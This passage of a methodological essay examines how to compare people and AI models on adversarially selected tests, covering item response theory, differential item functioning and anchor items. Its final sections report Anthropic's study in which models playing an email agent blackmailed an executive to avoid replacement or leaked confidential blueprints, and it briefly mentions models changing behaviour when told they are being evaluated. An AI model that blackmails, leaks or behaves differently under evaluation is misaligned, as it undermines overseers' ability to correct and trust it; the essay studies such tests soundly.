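| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Skilled people had a predicted lead of 17 points on AdvQA, and the bonus for information nearly doubled it, so the dataset's score of 0.31 is not a 31-point gap. The models date from 2020 to 2024, so these figures apply to much weaker systems than those of late 2026. Sung and colleagues recalculated the scores year by year as they added newer models. TrickMe's score started highest and fell sharply, those of FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022, and AdvQA's fell least.

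The human groups differed between tests too. Eight teams of three or four trivia experts answered AdvQA along with online participants, while online workers answered Bamboogle. "Skilled" means above average within each group, so it is a higher standard in a group that includes teams of experts. Some of the difference between 0.31 and −0.21 probably reflects who took the tests.

### Why every margin has the same sign

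A larger problem is that the formula gives every item's margin within one test the same sign as the overall gap in ability. The function σ is increasing, and a and b are the same for both groups. If a is positive and θ_H is greater than θ_M, then a(θ_H − b) is greater than a(θ_M − b) at any difficulty, so the margin is positive. If θ_H is smaller, the margin is negative. The terms 1 + δ and 1 + κ are always positive, so they can't reverse the sign.

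The result depends on discriminations being positive, and they are, because the prior described in both the paper's appendix and the documentation for the code, *AdvScore* (2025), rules out negative values. However, the paper gives margins of −0.01 and 0.02 for two FM2 items. A single fit of this kind can't produce both, so they probably come from separate fits, or one of them is a mistake.

Sung and colleagues treat a positive margin as the sign of an adversarial item, and report that every question in AdvQA has a positive AdvScore. That result was inevitable once skilled people did better than models overall, even if some of the questions were easier for models, so it isn't evidence that the questions were carefully written.

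The reverse happened with Bamboogle, where models did better overall. One question asks when the university where plutonium was discovered was founded. People answered it correctly 45% of the time and models 17%, yet its AdvScore is −0.365. Working back through the formula gives a predicted margin of about −0.21, which means skilled models are predicted to beat skilled people by about 21 points. This margin isn't strictly comparable with the raw rates, which cover everyone rather than only the skilled groups. Sung and colleagues take such cases as proof that raw success rates mislead. A more likely explanation is that the question really was unusually hard for models and the formula could not represent this.

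AdvScore therefore can't find the items that single out models. The size of the margin varies, but it is largest for items that discriminate sharply and whose difficulty is about halfway between the two groups' abilities. Such items would be valuable even in a test for people alone. The average margin is more useful as a summary of a whole test, because it shows whether skilled people or skilled models did better on the test and roughly by how much.

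Fitting people and models on one scale can't show why people did better. If every item were one logit harder for models than for people of equal ability, the fit would place the models one logit lower and predict exactly the same answers as a fit that accounted for the extra difficulty.

If a model's behavior changes uniformly across items, item response theory can fit the change as a difference in ability, which makes it hard to detect. In one experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then checked for answer patterns that did not match each model's estimated ability. When the instruction affected only one category of harmful requests, the check flagged 90% of the runs, at a setting that also flagged 10% of normal models. When it affected every item, the median ability estimate rose by 1.69 logits, but the check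 flagged only 35% of the runs.

### Several abilities at once

Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, replaced the single ability with several. Their method, CAIMIRA, gives each test-taker an ability θ_k on each of several dimensions and each item a difficulty b_k on each. An item also has a relevance r_k for each dimension, and the relevances add up to 1:

$$P = \sigma\left(\sum_k r_k(\theta_k - b_k)\right)$$

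Under this formula, the gap in logits between a person and a model on an item is the average of their gaps on the separate dimensions, weighted by relevance, so its sign can change from item to item. Suppose people lead by one logit on the first dimension and models lead by one logit on the second. People then lead by 0.6 logits on an item that is 80% about the first dimension and 20% about the second, and models lead by 0.6 if those weights are reversed. CAIMIRA can therefore identify kinds of item that favour one side, which AdvScore cannot do. But the formula gives the same gap for any two items with the same relevances, so CAIMIRA still cannot detect a single item that exploits a quirk of one model.

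The items came from Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question is a series of clues that get easier. Gor and colleagues turned each question into several items, with one clue, then two, and so on, for a total of 3,042. The study tested about 70 AI systems, including language models, search systems and combinations of the two. A program estimated each item's relevances and difficulties from its text, so CAIMIRA can place a new question on the scale before anyone has answered it.

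The human data covered 155 players, but most had tried only a few dozen questions. Gor and colleagues therefore built 20 artificial test-takers, each a single player or a group of 5, 10 or 15 players with similar skill. Groups answered by majority vote. If a player answered correctly after two clues, the researchers also counted the player as correct with three or more. If a player answered wrongly, they also counted the player as wrong with fewer clues. This is plausible for a game in which the clues get easier, but it means that many of the human "answers" are inferred.

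Five dimensions were enough, since adding more barely improved the predictions. Gor and colleagues named each dimension by looking at which questions scored high on it.

| Dimension | Typical question | Who did well |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive recall | Hints at a work or character without naming anyone | People, ahead of GPT-4-Turbo |
| History and events | Links people, places and events | Large language models, often ahead of people |
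| Scientific facts | Asks about a concept in a science | People and large language models |
| Cultural records | Asks who wrote, composed or led something | Easy for most test-takers |
| Complex semantics | Describes a popular event in long, intricate sentences | Systems that could search for documents |

The contrast between the first two dimensions is the most informative. People did well when they had to guess what a vague description referred to, while large models did well when the question was complicated but clearly stated what was missing. But the human lead on the first dimension depends partly on the groups of people. Gor and colleagues conclude that GPT-4-Turbo matched individual people on complex questions of this kind. They also caution that the questions had been public since 2011, so the models may have seen them in training.

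People and language models had to name the answer, but the search systems had an easier task. Those that returned documents got a point if the answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text. The search systems' abilities are therefore not directly comparable with the others', even though they are formally on the same scale.

Quizbowl questions are useful for a human baseline because they were written for competitions between people and weren't selected against a model. But the players were enthusiasts, and the dimensions come from English-language trivia. Different questions or models could produce other dimensions, and the 2024 results don't show where current models stand on these five.

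### Whose answers set the scale

Researchers can also estimate the items' difficulties from people's answers alone and then place models on the resulting scale. According to the review by Takayama and Shimizu, Lalor and colleagues did this for a test of textual understanding in 2016. This makes a model's ability easy to interpret as its position among the people who took the test. In 2019 the same group estimated difficulties from the answers of neural networks instead, and found some items that were harder or easier for machines than for people.

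More recent work has tried using models as a cheap supplement to human test-takers. Liu and colleagues (2025) compared item difficulties estimated from six language models with those estimated from people, and added model answers to a small human sample. Takayama and Shimizu report that this brought some benefits, but the models' abilities covered only a narrow range and the results depended on how the researchers combined the two groups. The narrow range is a problem because estimating an item's discrimination requires answers from both weaker and stronger test-takers.

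Takayama and Shimizu propose using the probabilities that a model gives to each answer option, which carry more information than a single right or wrong answer. In their simulations, adding 50 test-takers with probabilities to 100 with ordinary answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with ordinary answers. They suggest that such data could help when human answers are scarce, if there are good grounds for putting people and models on one scale.

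Takayama and Shimizu's results for 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards show how easily the way answers are recorded can distort comparisons. One leaderboard recorded the probability of the correct option, and the other recorded whether the model's chosen answer was right. The models generally came out less able when the researchers used the probabilities, even though the items and their estimated difficulties were the same. Most of the average difference in scores disappeared when the researchers converted the probabilities into choices by counting the most probable option as the model's answer.

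A model that always gives the correct option a probability of 60% earns 0.6 per item by the first method and 1 by the second. A person who is 60% sure of the correct option would choose it and get full marks. If researchers put people's choices and models' probabilities on the same scale, they would probably place the models too low, even on items that were not selected against them.

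## Telling lower ability from items that disadvantage models

A single scale for people and models works only if each item is equally hard for a person and a model of the same ability. Adversarial selection gives good reason to doubt this, since an item may have been chosen because it exploits a weakness peculiar to models. Examiners have worked for decades on ways to detect *differential item functioning* (DIF), which occurs when an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Their methods work well when only a few items are suspect, but much less well when the test maker chose every item because a model failed it.

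### A difference in ability or a difference in the item

In *A DIF Primer*, Zieky (2003) explains how the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test developer, looks for DIF. In one of his examples, a question about breast cancer on a licensing test for nurses may be easier for women than for men who know just as much about nursing overall. ETS also found that questions about military matters tend to be harder for women than for men with the same total score.

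A difference in scores isn't enough to show DIF. If one group of nurses had studied more, it would do better on most questions, and examiners would call that *impact*, a real difference in ability. To separate impact from DIF, examiners have to "compare the comparable" (Dorans and Holland, 1992, *DIF Detection and Description*), which means comparing members of the two groups who have the same ability.

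In item response theory, the simplest kind of DIF is an extra difficulty d that applies to only one group. If that group is the models, the chances of a right answer are

$$P_{\text{person}} = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad P_{\text{model}} = \sigma(\theta - b - d)$$

Suppose a person and a model both have an ability of 1, and the items have a difficulty of 0 and a shift d of 1.5. The person gets 73% of the items right, and the model gets σ(−0.5), or 38%. An analyst who left d out of the formula would estimate the model's ability at −0.5, which is 1.5 logits below the person's.

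This is *uniform* DIF, because d is the same at every level of ability. An item's discrimination can also differ between groups, so that the disadvantage grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews methods for both kinds, but uniform DIF is enough to show what goes wrong with adversarially selected tests.

### Comparing test-takers with the same score

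The best-known check for DIF comes from medicine. Mantel and Haenszel published it in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, showed how to apply it to test items. The analyst sorts test-takers by total score and compares the two groups on one item at each score level. Suppose that 100 people and 100 models have the same total score, and that they answer the item like this:

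| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 40 |
| Models | 30 | 70 |

The people's odds of a right answer are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the models' odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.5. If the item worked the same way for both groups, the ratio would be close to 1. The natural logarithm of 3.5, about 1.25, is an estimate of d in logits.

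ETS multiplies this logarithm by −2.35 to put it on its "delta" scale, which gives −2.9 here. The minus sign means the item is harder for the models. ETS puts an item in category C, for the largest differences, if its absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. With 200 test-takers the standard error is about 0.7, so this item easily qualifies. Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, part of the manual for a program that fits Rasch models, gives the equivalent limit as 0.64 logits. ETS puts items below 0.43 logits in category A, for little or no difference.

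A real analysis combines all the score levels. If level k has N_k test-takers, the combined odds ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_k (\text{people right})_k \, (\text{models wrong})_k / N_k}{\sum_k (\text{people wrong})_k \, (\text{models right})_k / N_k}$$

If people at a second, higher score level got the item right 80 times out of 100 and models got it right 60 times, the ratio at that level would be 2.7 and the combined ratio would be 3.1.

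Logistic regression does the same job with an equation. It predicts the answer to an item from the total score S and the group G, which is 0 for people and 1 for models:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 SG$$

If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, the item shows uniform DIF. If β₃ differs from zero, the size of the disadvantage depends on the score. The Mantel–Haenszel method can miss this kind of DIF because it averages over all score levels.

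Both methods need people and models with the same scores, but a test with two-sided selection may not have any. If every person scores above 80% and every model below 20%, no person can be matched with a model. Both methods also need many test-takers in each group, and few studies have 100 models at one score level. Running a few models repeatedly doesn't solve this, because the runs are not independent test-takers.

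The total score must also be a good measure of ability. According to *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989), Holland and Thayer showed that under the Rasch model, an item that works alike for both groups satisfies the method's definition of "no DIF". Wallin and Huang add that this holds only if every item in the score is free of DIF and all items have the same discrimination. When discrimination differs, a real difference in ability between people and models can look like DIF in an item that has none.

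### Why a test of selected items cannot settle the matter

Now suppose every item has the same shift of 1.5 against models. A model with an ability of 1 then has the same chance of success on each item as a person with an ability of −0.5. Models and people with the same total score will do equally well on every item, so all the odds ratios will be close to 1. The Mantel–Haenszel method would find no DIF, even though each item's shift is more than twice what ETS counts as large.

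No cleverer method can fix this, because the necessary information is not in the answers. Add any constant c to every item's shift and to every model's ability, and the two cancel:

$$\sigma\big((\theta + c) - b - (d + c)\big) = \sigma(\theta - b - d)$$

Each of the following explanations therefore predicts exactly the same score for a model on items of difficulty 0.

| Model's ability (θ) | Shift on every item (d) | Predicted score |
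|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 38% |
| −1 | −0.5 | 38% |

In the first row the model is as able as a person with an ability of 1, and the test heavily disadvantages it. In the last row the model is two logits less able, and the test slightly favours it. More items, more models or more people would make the 38% more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose between the rows, which statisticians call an identification problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, conclude that without further assumptions it is "impossible to disentangle" DIF from a difference in ability.

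The answers do show how items compare with each other. If one item has a shift of 2 and another a shift of 0.5, the first disadvantages models by 1.5 logits more than the second, and adding c to both shifts leaves that difference unchanged. In *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, Bechger and Maris (2014) therefore define DIF as a property of pairs of items. Their test can show that the difference in difficulty between two items isn't the same for both groups, but not which item is responsible.

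An invented example in Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, shows how much can depend on this. Pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school take the same three arithmetic items:

1. 365 − 277
2. (4 + 2 × 3) − 7
3. an addition of fractions

The gap in difficulty between items 2 and 3 is the same for both groups, but item 1's difficulty relative to them differs. One reading is that item 1 is the anomaly, because the other two kept their relative positions. Experts who know the curriculum argue instead that item 1 is the only one both groups should find easy. Item 2 depends on the order of operations, which still confuses some of the younger children, and item 3 depends on converting fractions, which secondary pupils know better how to do. Both readings fit the data equally well, but if a pass mark is set on the first group's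 scale, half of the second group passes under one reading and only about 10% under the other.

### Anchor items

To choose between such readings, analysts need *anchor items*, which they assume work the same way for both groups. This assumption fixes an anchor's shift at zero. No constant can then be added to it, so one valid anchor is enough in principle to separate ability from DIF.

A bad anchor causes errors throughout the test. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five items work the same way for both groups, and the other two are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If an analyst uses the item with the 0.8-logit difference as the anchor, that group seems 0.8 logits more able than it is, and the three unbiased items seem 0.8 logits too hard for it. The anchor item appears unbiased, and the model fits the data as well as before.

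Examiners usually don't know in advance which items are sound, so they often use a procedure called *purification*. ETS runs a preliminary analysis, removes the items with high DIF values from the total score, and then matches test-takers again on the remaining items. Other versions repeat the cycle until the list of removed items stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable list doesn't prove the remaining items are sound. If most of the items have a similar shift, the few without it look unusual, and purification may remove those sound items instead.

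Chen and colleagues propose a more principled method, but it depends on a similar assumption. Among explanations that fit the answers equally well, it chooses the one with the least total DIF. In their example, eight of ten items have no DIF and two have a difference of one logit. The correct explanation has a total of 2. The rival explanation, which shifts the other group's ability by one logit and attributes DIF to the eight sound items, has a total of 8, so the method rejects it. If all items discriminate equally well, the method always chooses correctly when more than half of them are free of DIF.

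That assumption is reasonable for a school exam, where examiners expect to find a few bad questions, but adversarial selection can easily make bad questions the majority. Suppose eight of the ten items have a shift of one logit against models and two have none. The correct explanation has a total shift of 8 logits. The false explanation, that models are one logit less able and the two sound items favour them, has a total of only 2, so the method picks it. Wallin and Huang list DIF that is widespread or mostly in one direction among the field's unresolved problems. A test made of a model's failures is likely to have both features.

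The anchors for such a test must therefore come from outside the selected set, for example from items written or sampled without looking at any model's answers. Suppose a person scores 73% both on the selected items and on a set of outside anchors, all of difficulty 0, while a model scores 38% on the selected items. The model's score on the anchors then indicates whether it has lower ability or the selected items disadvantage models.

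| Model's score on the anchors | Model's ability (θ) | Shift on the selected items (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 38% | −0.5 | 0 |

The 35-point gap on the selected items is due entirely to the items themselves in the top row, and entirely to the model's lower ability in the bottom row. The answers must be new, because the answers used to select the items would exaggerate the shift. There must also be many anchors, because with 25 the standard error of the model's estimated ability would be about 0.4 logits, too large to distinguish reliably between the last two rows.

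Outside anchors can be biased too. If they come from old exams that were in the models' training data, they may be half a logit easier for models than for equally able people. The models would then seem half a logit more able than they are, and the selected items would seem to disadvantage them by half a logit more than they do. Even with biased anchors, researchers can use the answers to estimate the difference in shift between selected and unselected items, because this only compares items with each other. They can therefore measure how much worse models do on the selected items than their results on ordinary items would predict, even if they disagree about whether the ordinary items are fair.

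### Do people and models find the same items hard?

If people and models agreed perfectly on which items are harder, all items would have the same shift, and selection could not pick out the items that most disadvantage models. Published comparisons range from close agreement to almost none.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, review several studies comparing item difficulty for language models and people. The closest agreement they report comes from a 2025 study in which the order of item difficulty for GPT-3.5 correlated at 0.87 with the order for people, where 1 would be a perfect match. The difficulty values themselves were typically off by 1.9 logits, on items that spanned only 4 logits. Some of that error could come from every item being harder or easier for the model by the same amount, which nobody can distinguish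 from a difference in ability.

At the other end, *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues estimated item difficulties from the answers of 65 language models. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.35 with the items' established difficulties. Random error from having just 65 test-takers is unlikely to explain such a low figure on its own, because it would usually lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.9 if item difficulties vary by about a logit.

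Zhou and colleagues used the answers of 536 middle-school students to 15 fraction-subtraction problems. They asked eight versions of language models to answer as a typical student would, 536 times each. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with its reasoning mode on, the correlation between the simulated and real students' order of difficulty was 0.24. It rose to 0.86 when they told the model which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each imaginary student had mastered. It reached 0.90 when the mix of skills matched that of the real students.

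The 0.24 calls for caution because the researchers singled this model out for its large improvement. Models also tend to get nearly all such problems right, and when they do, a few errors determine the whole order of difficulty. Still, the improvement suggests a reason for the mismatch. Fraction problems are hard for students because many students lack a particular skill, so there is no reason to expect the same problems to be hard for a model that has all five skills.

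Physics teachers have compared people and models item by item. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) found that the ChatGPT of the time got some items right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, while students' success rates were less extreme. That contrast is partly an artefact, because repeated runs of one model resemble one student taking the test many times, and that student would also get many items consistently right or wrong. Models failing items that most students pass is stronger evidence that those items disadvantage models. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compared 267 first-year physics students with three language models on 21 items, running each model 30 times. On five items, the models differed sharply from the students and from one another, so a shift measured for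 models as a group may not apply to any particular model.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* uses DIF analysis to compare students with six chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on a high-school chemistry test and a university entrance exam. It includes a negative control, a comparison where no real difference should appear, to show how often the method raises false alarms. Subject experts then examined the flagged items to work out what made them easier or harder for chatbots.

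That study aimed to find exam questions that are vulnerable to cheating with AI. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) had the related aim of detecting AI-written answers to multiple-choice tests. Such detection can work only if models' patterns of right and wrong answers differ from students'. A teacher would be selecting adversarially if they responded, as they sensibly might, by keeping the questions that are unusually hard for chatbots, and the resulting exam would be a poor basis for comparing students with AI.

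The educational tests in these studies were designed to measure students, not to defeat a model. So at least some differences in difficulty exist before any adversarial selection, and selection can then concentrate them in one test. Researchers who put people and models on one scale don't always check for this. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares models' answers with a scale built from people's answers, and acknowledges that it did not establish that the items work the same way for people and models.

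Test makers can't reliably get around the problem by asking a model which items people will find hard. Wang and colleagues tried this with 1,443 reading and writing questions labelled easy, medium or hard. All the language models they tested had trouble recognising the hard ones, and the newest, GPT-5.4, tended to rate questions as easier than they were.

### An anchor-based analysis in practice

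Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) give an example of a full anchor-based analysis in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They asked whether translation makes some items harder for language models than others. They ran 102 models on every version of MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in 11 languages. The two groups in each comparison were therefore the same models working in English and in another language, with no human test-takers.

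The analysis has five steps:

1. Fit a Rasch model separately for each language, which gives each problem one difficulty per language.
2. Rank the problems by difficulty within each language, and measure how much each problem's rank varies across languages.
3. Take the quarter of problems with the most stable ranks as anchors.
4. Use the anchors to put English and the other language on one scale. This removes any difference that affects all the anchors equally, such as models being worse at Swahili in general.
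5. For each remaining problem, test whether its difficulty still differs between the two languages, with a correction for testing many problems at once.

On average, 48% of the tested problems showed significant DIF relative to English. The rate ranged from 34% to 63% across languages and was highest for Swahili and Telugu. The average shift was 1.14 logits, above the 0.64 that ETS counts as large. On Global MMLU, a set of translated exam questions, 32% of the tested items showed DIF and the average shift was 1.5 logits. Dhar and colleagues estimate that, for a model that would otherwise have an even chance of answering correctly, the shifts on both tests change that chance by about 22 percentage points on average.

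Since the anchors were not tested, the 48% corresponds to about 36% of all the maths problems. The procedure also used the most stable problems as anchors and tested only the rest, so it was bound to find more DIF than a test of randomly chosen problems would. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and much larger ones might handle translation better. Even so, a third of the problems is a lot, given that the translations were meant to be equivalent and the test-takers were the same. Comparing people with models also changes the test-taker, so there is little reason to assume DIF would be rarer there.

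The study picks its anchors by stable rank, which would be unsafe for an adversarially selected test because a stable rank shows only that an item keeps its place relative to the others. If translation into Swahili made all 250 problems one logit harder, every rank would stay the same, and the analysis would attribute the whole change to lower model ability in Swahili. Dhar and colleagues can accept this because they set out to find individual problems that change in translation, and lower overall performance in a language is a separate matter. In a comparison of people and models on selected items, however, the dispute may be about the uniform part of the shift.

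Small shifts can also add up without any single item being flagged. Suppose every item in a test has a shift of 0.4 logits against models, and the analyst has perfect anchors from outside the test. Every item would fall into ETS's category A, but a model that would otherwise have an even chance on each item would score 40% instead of 50%. In an ordinary test, some small shifts favour one group and some the other, so they partly cancel in the total score. Selecting items that a model fails makes it more likely that the shifts all disadvantage models.

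### When the disadvantage belongs to the ability

An item can show DIF without being unfair. Someone defending an adversarial test could argue that its items are harder for models because models are bad at part of what the test measures. If so, the shift is a finding about models, and removing it would hide the weakness that the test makers were looking for.

Educational testing supports this argument. The nursing question on breast cancer may favour women, but Zieky considers it fair if every nurse ought to know the answer, and possibly unfair in a test of general knowledge. ETS avoids military questions in tests of general skills but needs questions about wars in a test of American history. For Zieky, an item is unfair only if the DIF comes from something the item isn't intended to measure. No statistic can establish that, so someone has to judge what the item is meant to measure.

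Such cases are common. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 English and maths items for American schools, then looked for the words behind the predictions. Many of the words belonged to small topics that the test plans deliberately included. Zieky gives the example of a maths test with many algebra questions and few on geometry. Students with the same total score are well matched on algebra but may differ widely in geometry, so the geometry questions show DIF even if nothing is wrong with them.

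Language models could easily have uneven skills of this kind. If a reasoning test contains mostly verbal puzzles and a few spatial ones, and models are weaker at the spatial ones, the spatial puzzles will show DIF against models. They still belong in the test if reasoning is taken to include spatial reasoning. Deleting every item that is unusually hard for models would be another form of selection, and it would push models' scores towards human level whatever their abilities.

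Other shifts are clearly irrelevant to the ability. For example, the official answer may be wrong, or an item may require an answer format that the model's software handles badly. A test can also disadvantage people, as it did the V* participants who could not zoom in. Bechger and colleagues found significant differences in the relative difficulty of 15 intelligence-test items between 12-year-olds who took them on a computer and another group who took them on paper, although the items looked exactly the same. Those differences presumably had little to do with intelligence, and the ways people and models receive a test usually differ far more than screen and paper do.

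Researchers can sometimes tell which kind of shift they have by changing only the suspected cause in an item. Lin and colleagues' trivia versions of the TruthfulQA questions served a similar purpose. If models do much better on an item after a harmless format change, the format was probably the problem. If they fail the item in every format while people pass it, the weakness is more likely to be real.

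Even if every item in a test measures something relevant, the test can exaggerate the gap. Suppose 90% of the items in a pool are verbal, with no shift, and 10% are spatial, with a shift of 1.5. As before, the person and the model both have an ability of 1 on the verbal items, and all items have a difficulty of 0. After adversarial selection, half of the remaining items are spatial.

| | Person | Model | Gap in points |
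|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal items | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| Spatial items | 73% | 38% | 35 |
| Whole pool (10% spatial) | 73% | 70% | 4 |
| Selected test (50% spatial) | 73% | 55% | 18 |

Every spatial item is a fair test of spatial reasoning, and the model's weakness is real. But the gap in "reasoning" is more than four times as large on the selected test as in the pool, only because the model's failures determined how many spatial items the test contains. The defence that the items are relevant therefore justifies the 35-point gap on spatial items, but not the 18-point gap as a measure of reasoning in general. To justify an overall figure, the test makers would have to choose the share of spatial items without regard to which items a model failed.

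ETS handles the same conflict with a written plan that sets in advance what each test must cover. Test developers may use a category C item only if the plan can't be met without it. They must record why they needed it, get a reviewer's independent agreement, and justify their view that the difference isn't unfair. Makers of AI tests could adopt a similar rule for items that are much harder for models.

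People and models may even be too different for a single scale to describe both. *Position* raises this possibility for personality tests, arguing that if the items work differently for people and language models, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have one at all. This doubt applies less to abilities such as arithmetic, because the correct answers are the same for people and models. But if the difficulty of most items shifts by large and varied amounts between people and models, an overall difference in ability mainly reflects the choice of items, and separate results for each skill are more informative.

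## What a human comparison means in tests of model conduct

Item response theory and DIF analysis both start from items that have a right answer. In a conduct test, somebody has to set a norm for which behaviour counts as right, and unlike the answer to a sum, that norm often differs between people and models. An employee who learns that a new colleague will replace them may argue, appeal or call a lawyer, and few people would think worse of them, but safety researchers usually count it as a failure when a model tries to prevent its own replacement. Other norms are also stricter for models. A novelist with teenage readers can describe a stabbing more graphically than OpenAI wants its models to describe one to a user under 18. When people and models score differently on such a norm, the gap may only reflect which of them the norm was written for.

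Conduct also depends heavily on the situation. Let *w* be the share of a model's use that consists of situation *s*, and *r* the rate at which the model misbehaves in it. Its overall rate of misbehaviour in use is then

$$R = \sum_s w_s \, r_s$$

Serious misbehaviour is so rare in ordinary use that a random sample of a few hundred situations would probably contain none. Test makers therefore collect or write situations in which it is likely. This gives them high values of *r* but no information about *w*.

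People have their own values of *w* and *r*, and researchers seldom measure either. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, cite a review of language-model tests in which eight of the nine safety tests had no human baseline and four had no definition of the behaviour they were supposed to measure.

### Hard cases and ordinary conversations

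The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a family of models released in July 2026, describes two ways OpenAI measures its models' conduct. They differ mainly in how OpenAI chooses the conversations.

The first is Production Benchmarks, a set of tests containing difficult conversations of the kind that real users have with ChatGPT. Models had nearly reached the maximum score on OpenAI's older tests, so the company built these around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is adversarial selection from real use, with OpenAI's own earlier models as the adversary. The score is the share of replies that don't break OpenAI's policies. The company warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

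The second, deployment simulation, tries to estimate what will happen in that traffic before a model's release:

1. Take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. Leave out conversations that include images or other media.
2. Remove the last reply in each conversation and have the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write another.
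3. Label the new replies automatically for violations of each policy.

OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. To test the accuracy of such forecasts, it also simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations and compared the results with the model's actual behavior. The median error was a factor of 1.2. An error of that size would put the true harassment rate between about 7 and 10 per 100,000. Errors were larger for rarer violations.

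The two methods can produce very different failure rates for the same model. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5% of a set of hard harassment cases (an invented figure), that would be about 580 times its forecast rate in ordinary conversations. Both rates could be right, because the 5% would be an average of *r* over situations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, while the forecast is an estimate of *R*.

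The forecast uses a sample of conversations in which users were replying to GPT-5.5, and nobody knows how they would have continued with the new model. The automatic labels are also imprecise for rare behaviour. The simulation showed two statistically significant changes from GPT-5.5: disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for significance and did not correct for testing several categories, so either change could be a false alarm.

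Selection also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations, including the Production Benchmarks. If Sol's failures supplied some of the cases, part of that improvement is regression to the mean. A simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks is better evidence because it replays ordinary work instead of known failures. In that simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

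None of these figures has a human counterpart, and it would be hard to produce one for ordinary traffic. If people replying to the same conversations broke the harassment policy as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, researchers would need about 290,000 replies to see 25 violations, and the standard error would still be a fifth of the estimate. With 1,000 replies, they would most likely see none. A human baseline is therefore practical only on hard cases, where the choice of cases affects the result most.

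### Scenarios written to elicit blackmail

The best-known conduct test built to produce failures is a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In the study, a model plays Alex, an AI agent that reads and sends email at a fictional company. In one scenario, Alex learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. In another, a rival company asks Alex for confidential military blueprints.

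Anthropic tested 16 models with 100 runs each. In some versions, Alex had instructions to serve American interests, a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. The table shows how often six of the models took the harmful action.

| Model | Blackmail: conflict and threat of replacement | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
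| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

GPT-4.1 seems either very dangerous or harmless, depending on the version of the test. When Anthropic varied only the goal in Claude Opus 4's instructions, the share of runs in which it leaked blueprints ranged from 2% to 84%. A human baseline from one version would show little about how people and models compare on the others.

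Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave, rather than sampling scenarios from office work. Those two were in effect the adversary models. Anthropic also removed harmless alternatives by implying in the emails that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him.

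The prompts still worked on most of the other models, which Anthropic had not necessarily expected, so the behaviour is not limited to the two Claude models. The ranking is less trustworthy, because Anthropic didn't search for scenarios that elicit the behaviour from other companies' models but not from Claude.

Anthropic acknowledged that real situations offer more options, and it knew of no such case in real use at the time. Placing the affair right next to the news of the shutdown may also have suggested to the models that they were supposed to use it. In control versions with neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick.

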